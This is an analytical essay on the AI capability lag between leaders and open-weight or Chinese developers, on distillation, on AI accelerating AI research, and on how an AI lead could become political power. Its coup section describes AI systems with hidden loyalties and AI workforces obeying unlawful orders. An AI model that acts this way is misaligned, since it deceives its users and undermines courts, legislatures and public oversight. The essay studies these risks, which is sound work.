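The four-month figure rests on a lenient test, and open-weight models probably lag by closer to six or seven months. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To judge significance, the researchers randomly redrew the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws. If it must have the higher score outright, the lag rises to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

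The lag also depends on the length of the task. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Through most of 2025, AISI estimated the lag at 6 to 10 months, so open-weight models had gained ground by July. The October figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that they have lost ground since.

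Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two gaps mostly involve the same companies. The 14-month maximum came after GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at only about 3%, the lowest on record. Even if that is right, the lag could still be many months. In Epoch AI's May data, the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored about 5% less than OpenAI's best, and the frontier takes more than six months to rise by that much.

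Results also vary with who picks the tests. Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them, as scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and ranked third on an independent index. But it did much worse than leading US models when AISI and CAISI jointly tested how well it could exploit software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI cautions that its estimate of K3's hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

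A model that scores well may still not be useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight reasoning model that alarmed investors in January 2025. But they think Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

All these estimates look backwards. Using a June 2026 snapshot of another index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level a closed model had first reached 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Fable 5 already scored 60, and nobody could know in June how long an open-weight model would take to reach that score. If a leader jumps ahead, the measured lag stays short at first, then grows with every month that rivals fail to match the jump.

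### From under 1% to over 70% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful case because no developer had a lead when it launched. In this test, an AI system plays small, unfamiliar games and has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports these scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

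Both companies went from scoring almost no points to scoring most of those available within the same eight months. If one found a method the other lacked, the advantage did not last long.

The 9-point gap between them means little. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so the choice of setup made about three times as much difference as the choice of company. ARC-AGI-3 is also public, so every developer could see that its models were failing and work on the problem. A company could keep a lead longer in a skill that nobody outside it was testing.

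### How a method gets out

Publication is the simplest way for a method to spread. Grogan points out that DeepSeek built R1's base model with published techniques, such as a design that uses only 37 billion of the network's 671 billion parameters at a time. He concludes that training large models no longer gives a company a lasting advantage. As evidence, he compares R1's reported training cost of under $6 million with a forecast by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that frontier training would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026.

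This exaggerates the saving, because it compares one finished model with a forecast for much larger ones. A fairer comparison is with o1, the OpenAI model that R1 roughly matched. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. That is still an impressive saving, but leading companies read the same papers, so a published method helps them too.

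Unpublished know-how can spread when researchers change jobs, as when some left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a smaller French company. But researchers also move to the leading companies, which pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Trailing companies may not gain more from these moves than they lose.

Rivals can also rediscover a method, sometimes knowing little more than that it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some using several times less compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first runner showed it was possible. But even a rival that fully understood a new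 model on the day of its release would have to train its own, which might take three months.

Someone who stole the weights could skip that wait. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list espionage and smuggled chips among the ways Chinese developers draw on American work. It is hard to measure how much espionage contributes. The steady lag of several months is some evidence that rivals do not routinely steal finished models, though they could be stealing them and keeping them for private use.

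### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is generally legal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, and it requires only the ability to ask the stronger model questions. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did it in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is reusing the result of one expensive query many times.

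DeepSeek's experiments show how much skill can pass from one model to another. The company distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, into Qwen models of several sizes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter one scored only 28.9%, so a model can be too small to acquire the larger model's skill.

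Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. That limit matters because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than on other work. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task will probably still need to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

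Distillation has become a diplomatic dispute between the US and China. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. At talks in Chengdu that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

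A US official told Reuters that Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic made an argument similar to Washington's in July while asking for tighter export controls, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Neither side is neutral, since Anthropic would benefit if its competitors slowed down and Chinese developers would rather have credit for their own work.

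American companies have recently become better at blocking distillation, which provides a rough test of how quickly rivals catch up when distillation is harder. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of these safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A US rule also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres that month. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely.

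If distillation were the main reason for the narrow gap, blocking it should hurt rivals more than losing chips does. So far the safeguards have contributed to one delay of perhaps a month or two. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 in November, and says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times its size. This fits the view that distillation is one factor among several, but the evidence is thin because the sources are anonymous, Moonshot's figure is a forecast, and some distillation may be getting past the safeguards.

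How rivals catch up affects how long a lead would last. A developer that relies on a stronger model's answers can follow closely, but it will have trouble overtaking the leader and will lose some of its speed if the leader slows down or stops selling access. A developer with its own methods, researchers and chips would keep advancing. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer think the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies deliberately slowed down.

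### What imitation costs

Even a rival that gets no help from the leader can wait for training to become cheaper. Take the earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. If a developer spends $1 billion to reach some level of capability, then t years later the same level costs

$1 billion / 6^t

That puts the cost at about $167 million after one year, $28 million after two and less than $5 million after three. Because the sixfold figure is so uncertain, the cost after one year could be anywhere from $20 million to $1 billion. The calculation also covers only the final training run. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research.

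By the formula, a rival with a tenth of the leader's training budget would have to wait about 15 months for efficiency gains alone to bring the leader's result within reach. The observed lag is nearer seven months, by which time the cost has fallen only 2.8-fold, so something else must explain the remaining factor of about 3.5. Distillation could explain it if Epoch AI is right that it cuts the cost several-fold, and so could unusually good engineering.

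Cheaper imitation does not necessarily shrink the leader's advantage. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of more efficient training in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). More actors can afford any given level of capability (the access effect), and every actor can get more capability from its existing budget (the performance effect). The actor with the largest budget can therefore use the same improvement to reach new capabilities.

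Suppose the leader spends $1 billion a year on training and ten rivals spend $200 million each. In the first year, only the leader can afford the best model. A year later that model costs $167 million, so all eleven can afford it. But the leader's $1 billion now buys what would have cost $6 billion the year before, while each rival's $200 million buys what would have cost $1.2 billion. The leader can still spend five times as much on its model as any rival. Rivals catch up only if they spend more, find better methods than the leader's, or compete at something where the leader has no room left to improve.

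Which effect matters more depends on the use. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each. The existence of a better model elsewhere is little help to someone whose browser is under attack. In a contest between two companies or two armies, the better model may decide the result, even if the other is very good by last year's standards.

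### Models that nobody outside can test

Published lags compare models that outsiders can test, but developers also have unreleased models. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one such model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model made headway on roughly one in eleven.

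Nobody outside OpenAI could run that model on the benchmarks, so no estimate of the public gap could include it, and outsiders cannot tell from the manuscripts how many months ahead it is. Epoch AI acknowledges that its figure may understate the true gap for this reason. Its May data list a Google DeepMind mathematics system as unreleased, with no index score.

The size of the error depends on how long each side holds its models back:

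actual lag = public lag + leader's delay − rival's delay

Suppose a rival releases a matching model seven months after the leader. If the leader held its model back for five months and the rival held its own back for one, the actual lag is 11 months. If both waited five months, the actual lag is still seven. Unreleased models are therefore most likely to distort the comparison with open-weight developers that release their best work quickly. They may distort the comparison between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google much less, if all three hold models back for about as long.

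Keeping a model private can also lengthen the lead, since nobody can distil a model they cannot query. But the owner gives up the revenue from selling it, and a competitor with a slightly worse product may take the customers. Keeping it private makes commercial sense only if the model is worth more inside the company than on the market, as it might be if it could do much of the company's research.

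## Whether AI that does AI research would lengthen a lead

Rivals have usually matched the best AI models within months, but people did most of the research in those years. Cotra and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argue that this record is a poor guide to a period in which AI does the research. If AI made research much faster, far more progress would happen in a few months. The leader's systems could then be vastly more capable than anyone else's, even if its rivals were no more months behind than before.

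### A loop that needs no new chips

Better algorithms raise software efficiency, which is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) distinguishes a feedback loop in AI software from loops that also improve chips or produce more of them. The software loop matters most for a lead because a developer could run it in data centres it already has, without waiting for new factories.

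Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into steps. A more capable model supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort. That effort also includes the compute that experiments need. The extra effort then produces a more capable model.

Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the loop could speed up or fade away. Forecasters summarise this with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles once. If r is 2, doubling that effort makes software four times as efficient.

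Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much research effort each month. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the AI researchers get through it at twice the rate. It therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long. With r = 1 this comes to exactly 1, so efficiency doubles at regular intervals. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last and progress slows down. With r = 1.2, each takes about 11% less time, and the eleventh doubling takes less than a third as long as the first. Progress accelerates without any new hardware whenever r is above 1, and keeps doing so until the easy gains run out and r falls.

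Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from past data that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. A later Forethought model used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 1, so these estimates do not settle whether it would. They also come from a period when research staff and compute were growing together, which makes it hard to tell how much progress the staff alone would have made.

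Forethought estimates a 40% chance that the first four months after full automation would bring three years' progress. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines full automation as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. The 40% depends on judgements about r and other uncertain inputs, so it is closer to an informed opinion than a measurement. Davidson wrote in November 2026 that acceleration "still could go either way". Even without acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

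### What a four-month lead would be worth

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, measures capability by a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If a rival trails by L months and capability doubles every d months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

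2^(L/d)

Three years of progress in four months would be nine times the normal pace, so the horizon would double every 0.4 months.

| Pace of progress | Rival trails by | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 4 months | About 2.2 times |
| Nine times faster | 4 months | About 1,000 times |
| Nine times faster, with rivals learning each advance within a month | 1 month | About 6 times |

The best public models in METR's tests have a horizon of up to 27 hours. If a rival had such a model and the leader's model had a horizon 1,000 times longer, the leader's model could do tasks that take a person more than 13 years of full-time work. In Bostrom's terms, the leader would then need less time to become unstoppable, so its existing lead could be long enough.

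These figures are only an illustration. A horizon 1,000 times longer does not make its owner 1,000 times as powerful, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This supports today's trend, but a 10% change could still move the factor of 1,000 to anywhere between about 550 and 2,200. The horizons themselves are less certain. If METR's estimates of human working time are off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

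### Can research labour replace compute?

AI systems doing research would still have to test their ideas by training models, and better software would not give them more chips. To estimate how much this matters, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) asks how much extra research labour a company would need to double its overall rate of progress.

Capability grows through larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra then assumes that labour and compute for experiments are about equally important, so that

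research effort = √(labour × compute)

Tripling research effort with the same compute takes nine times the labour. She settles on a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises it to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Staff at Anthropic informally estimate their own gain at about 12 times.

On these assumptions, a ninefold speed-up would be much harder to achieve than a twofold one. Algorithms would have to improve 13 to 17 times as fast as before, which would take roughly 170 to 290 times the labour, and more once ideas became harder to find. A company that could run huge numbers of AI researchers might manage that, but a gain slightly above tenfold would not be enough.

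If research effort grows only with the square root of labour, doubling the labour raises it by about 41%, and r has to exceed 2 rather than 1 for progress to accelerate. Someone who expects the loop to accelerate can reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This reply works for small experiments, but it is weaker if the benefits of new methods appear only near the scale of the best models, as they have for some of the most important methods.

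Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found the same distinction in 2025, when they studied four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024. When they counted total research compute, labour appeared able to replace it. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier models, labour and compute appeared to be complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. The study leaves the question open because it covers only four companies and its two estimates differ so much.

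Davidson thinks recent experience rules out the view that compute was already the limit on progress. By his account, research labour at Anthropic has grown much faster than before while compute has not, and the pace of progress has still roughly doubled. If compute had already been the limit, the extra labour should have made little difference. He adds that compute could still become the limit a bit later, which he always thought more plausible. A doubling is compatible with compute capping progress at three or five times the old pace.

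A compute bottleneck would slow the leader, but it might not help smaller rivals. If chips limit how fast AI researchers can work, the company with the most chips can do the most research. Its lead would then depend on suppliers and investors rather than on a secret algorithm.

### The work that people would still do

Some research tasks might resist automation even if compute is plentiful. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks that depend on one another. The rate of progress then depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how badly a slow task holds up the rest. In the extreme case, where the slowest task sets the pace, the greatest possible speed-up on a fixed budget is

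1 / (1 − share of tasks automated)

however brilliant the AI is at its own tasks. Automating half the tasks can at most double the pace, and automating 90% can raise it tenfold. If tasks can make up for one another to some extent, the ceiling is higher, and 90% might allow a hundredfold gain. In the extreme case, getting 170 times as much done would require people to be left with less than 0.6% of the tasks.

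The tasks that remain seem to be mainly matters of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was worth choosing, so reinforcement learning is harder to use for this kind of judgement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found evidence of faster progress mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that this progress might not extend to work harder to verify.

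In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It added that research judgement might also be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire.

Anthropic's argument about judgement is reasonable, since models have acquired many other skills that people thought were out of reach. Its argument about incremental progress fits less well with the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the transformer and one corrected training rule account for most of the measured gain up to 2023. If rare ideas bring most of the benefit, automating the rest of the research might save less time than Anthropic expects, unless AI finds the rare ideas too.

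### Leaks, and rivals with AI of their own

The factor of 1,000 applies if rivals learn nothing from the leader for four months. If they learn each advance within one month, the factor falls to about 6, so how fast secrets leak matters as much as how fast research goes. A month would be unusually quick by past standards. If rivals needed three months just to train a matching model, the leader would be about 180 times ahead with research at nine times today's pace.

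But the leader has to train its models too. It could not fit ten doublings into four months if each one required a three-month training run. Very fast progress therefore requires much shorter training runs, or improvements that developers can add to an existing model. Rivals could use the same shortcuts once they learned about them.

Bostrom expects secrecy to become easier as AI replaces research staff, and Anthropic already believes it has know-how worth protecting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the most informative evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

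Rivals would also automate their research, but this would not close the gap straight away. Suppose the leader automates fully in January and makes nine times the normal progress for four months, after which the easy gains run out and it returns to today's pace. A rival reaches full automation in May, when it is about 1,000 times behind, and makes the same rapid progress over the next four months. By September it is again only about 2.2 times behind. The leader's extra advantage is temporary, so its importance depends on what the leader can do with it before September.

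A longer burst would keep the gap large for longer. If the leader sold access to its best model, rivals could use it for their own research and start their burst earlier. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, which would make it harder for one company to be the only one with a loop of AI improving AI.

A leader might also choose to hold back. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits on their models' capability and cross each limit only after they can better understand and monitor AI. Kaplan responded by publishing comparable data for Anthropic and writing that developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight. If the leaders kept to such limits and a trailing company did not, their lead would shrink.

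### What developers' own AI has done so far

*When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines rather than their value. In March, the company polled 130 research staff, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

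Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

In another test, teams of Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

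Anthropic also looked for early signs of judgement. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had sent a project in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the project turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. The increase shows that models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than researchers in general, because Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong.

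In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe its speed had doubled (Benzinga, 2026). METR staff then spent eleven weeks at the company with access to internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

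Anthropic's own assessment has since moved in the same direction. In its filing for a public share sale, the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly causing the speedup. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early-warning threshold.

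This is good evidence that AI is now speeding up AI research at one company, but the case for continued acceleration is harder to judge. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns ahead. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so outsiders cannot check the part that matters most for r. Specialists had also disagreed, before this evidence appeared, about where the use of AI in research was heading. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some saw it as a step towards full automation and others as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

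### Whether anyone is pulling away

A company can double its pace without gaining on its rivals if they do the same. METR's detailed assessment covered only Anthropic, and no equally detailed one exists for OpenAI or Google. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4 times. This could mean that Anthropic is moving faster than the rest, but METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

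Public results don't show any developer clearly pulling ahead either. In May 2026, after about seven months of faster progress, Anthropic was still about level with its closest rivals on the Epoch index. Unreleased models could be further apart. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos arrived and an otherwise unchanged pace, and that the acceleration became clear only when METR included internal models.

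A constant lag in months would not refute Cotra's argument, because she expects the capability gap to widen. At the earlier pace, a seven-month lag corresponded to about 8 points on the Epoch index. If the frontier moved twice as fast and rivals still trailed by seven months, the gap would grow to about 16 points. Anyone looking for the effect should therefore track the gap in points as well as in months, and include models that companies use only internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a developer's research AI performs and how the developer divides its compute. If several competing developers published these figures, outsiders could begin to see whether automation was helping one of them more than the others.

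## How a lead in AI could become political power

A company could have far better AI than anyone else and still have to pay taxes, obey court orders and answer to a legislature. To rule unchecked, it would have to overcome the people who enforce those obligations. AI might make this possible, because it could do work that rulers have always needed other people to do.

### Why rulers need other people

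A dictator relies on police officers, censors, analysts and clerks, any of whom may steal, leak or change sides. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky describes a trade-off between loyalty and competence in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). The most capable subordinates are also the most dangerous to him, since a general who wins wars is well placed to mount a coup. So dictators tend to appoint loyal but mediocre people, and govern badly as a result.

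Elected leaders depend on other people too. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) writes that officials have long protected democracy by stalling, leaking and refusing to cooperate, and warns that autocrats could use AI surveillance to find those who do. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the point to the whole population. Governments need workers who pay taxes, recruits who will fight, and a public that mostly obeys the law without being forced to. These needs gave governments reasons to fund schools and expand political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people in its security services, and they can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

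A plot to seize power is much easier to carry out if it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it or refusing to take part. If they decide independently, the chance that none does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only 20 people, the chance would be 0.99^20, or about 82%. Real soldiers and officials influence one another, so these figures are only an illustration.

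A thousand copies of one AI model would not decide independently. If the developer had trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, and the training worked, all the copies might refuse, but perhaps none would if the developer had trained it to obey someone plotting to seize power. The check on unlawful orders, which used to depend on many people's consciences, would then depend on how one organisation trained its model and who could change it.

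Some governments already want to replace staff with AI. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist, and that they need no salary and cannot be arrested. Such presenters also will not protest as Marina Ovsyannikova did soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when she walked onto a live news broadcast with an anti-war sign. These plans and boasts are better evidence of what rulers want than of what AI can do for them.

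### Three risk factors for a coup

In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power. They identified three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI.

Hadshar gave an example of a loyal workforce in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A head of state insists that the AI systems in the government and army obey the leader personally instead of the constitution. If the leader later cancels an election, much of the government's workforce will help. AI will have replaced some of the officials and court staff who might have objected, and the replacements may have no way to report abuses. The leader could set this up openly, defending it at first as a way to make the government more efficient.

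An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its users but favours one person or group. The danger is greatest if the government buys its AI from a company with a large lead, because the government then has few other suppliers to choose from. Cotra compares a government that relied on AI loyal to a company's chief executive with one staffed entirely by foreign double agents. Courts and legislatures could not respond to a hidden loyalty unless somebody found it.

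Exclusive access can arise between AI projects, when one developer has far more capable AI than the rest. It can also arise within a project, when a few senior people can use the best systems for purposes that their colleagues, the board and the government know nothing about.

Cotra describes two ways a company could use a very large lead. The first is to sell its AI to the state. Police need cars to catch criminals who drive, and they may likewise need AI to stop people who use AI for fraud, hacking or assassination. If only one company's systems were good enough, the police and the army would depend on that company completely. The second is to keep its best systems for itself and use them to develop weapons that would threaten even the US military.

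Which of these risk factors matters most depends on who is trying to seize power. A head of government already commands an army and mainly needs it to obey unlawful orders, which a loyal AI workforce would do. The head of an AI company has no army, and would need either an enormous lead over other developers or secret control of the AI systems that a government uses. Close competition between developers makes an enormous lead less likely, but it does much less to stop a small group inside one company, or a president who can get loyal systems from the second-best developer.

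### What generality adds

Taking and keeping power requires many kinds of expertise, including political strategy, persuasion, computer security and weapons engineering. A general-purpose learner could produce one system with all of them. A group that had to use specialised systems from separate companies would need each company to cooperate, and any of them could ask what the work was for, warn the authorities or cut the group off. The group would also need people who understood each field well enough to combine the results. With a single general system, the staff of the company that runs it might be the only outsiders who could notice what the group was doing.

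Generality also makes it easier to turn money into labour. Hadshar points out that a billionaire who wants more work done today is limited because people have particular skills and refuse some jobs, organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size, and raising and educating more workers takes many years. The owner of a general model can run more copies as soon as there is compute for them, and can switch the same copies from writing advertisements to analysing military budgets from one week to the next.

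But Hadshar does not think all this depends on a single general system. She expects even specialised AI systems to coordinate much more easily than people do. A company that owned ten thousand specialised services could therefore have nearly as much political power as one that owned a single general model. Specialisation protects the public mainly if the services belong to different owners who can refuse to work together. As with the economic question about Drexler's AI services, who owns the systems matters more than how many kinds of task each one does.

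A general model that anyone can use also helps the people who resist. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. An opposition party that could not afford a lawyer, a data analyst and a security expert might get a passable version of all three for the price of a subscription. But a government that can run a million copies of the same model has a big advantage over a party that can run a hundred, and Hadshar expects rich people and organisations to have much more compute than everyone else.

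### Capture while elections continue

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Hadshar imagines a future United States in which political parties increasingly use AI to choose their candidates. Large technology companies supply the systems, which are biased towards candidates who approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, and people vote for whoever promises the most generous state payments. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what the public reads and believes. Most people are getting richer and do not object.

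Hadshar describes three processes that combine: AI makes some people extremely wealthy, the public loses its ability to understand what is happening, and particular people or factions take control of organisations. The public might lose track because change is too fast or because powerful people deliberately cause confusion. Hadshar mostly expects familiar tactics, such as making deals and turning public opinion against opponents, but used by organisations that AI workforces have made 10 or 100 times as large. She told her interviewer, Qureshi, that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and that it is unclear whether they will work at the speed of AI.

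Qureshi objected that wealth already buys influence, and that earlier waves of automation also enriched small groups, such as factory owners in the Industrial Revolution. Hadshar agreed, and said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its current level forever. She worries that AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work. People can now withhold their labour, and nobody can take away their ability to work. If nobody needed their labour, most people would have little left to bargain with.

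People who lost their jobs would still have their votes, and an electorate living on state payments would have a strong reason to elect candidates who promised to tax AI companies more. Hadshar's scenario therefore depends more on the control of nominations and information than on the loss of jobs. That control is also the least certain part of the scenario, because voters could compare rival models' answers and journalists could test the models for bias.

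Competition between developers protects less against an elite capturing a government than it does against a coup. Rival companies can all want low taxes and weak regulation, and Hadshar allows that a whole sector, rather than one firm, could become dominant. An elite could therefore capture a government even if the leading developer were only weeks ahead of its rivals.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives figures that indicate how far the world is from that outcome. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies. No country accounts for more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company accounts for as much as 1%. Each of the four AI companies in Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045 would exceed 1%.

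### Losing control without a plotter

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their political influence even if nobody tried to take it. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors are doing so. A government automates its offices to save money, and its army to keep up with other countries. Each decision makes sense to the people making it, and companies and governments that don't automate lose business or fall behind.

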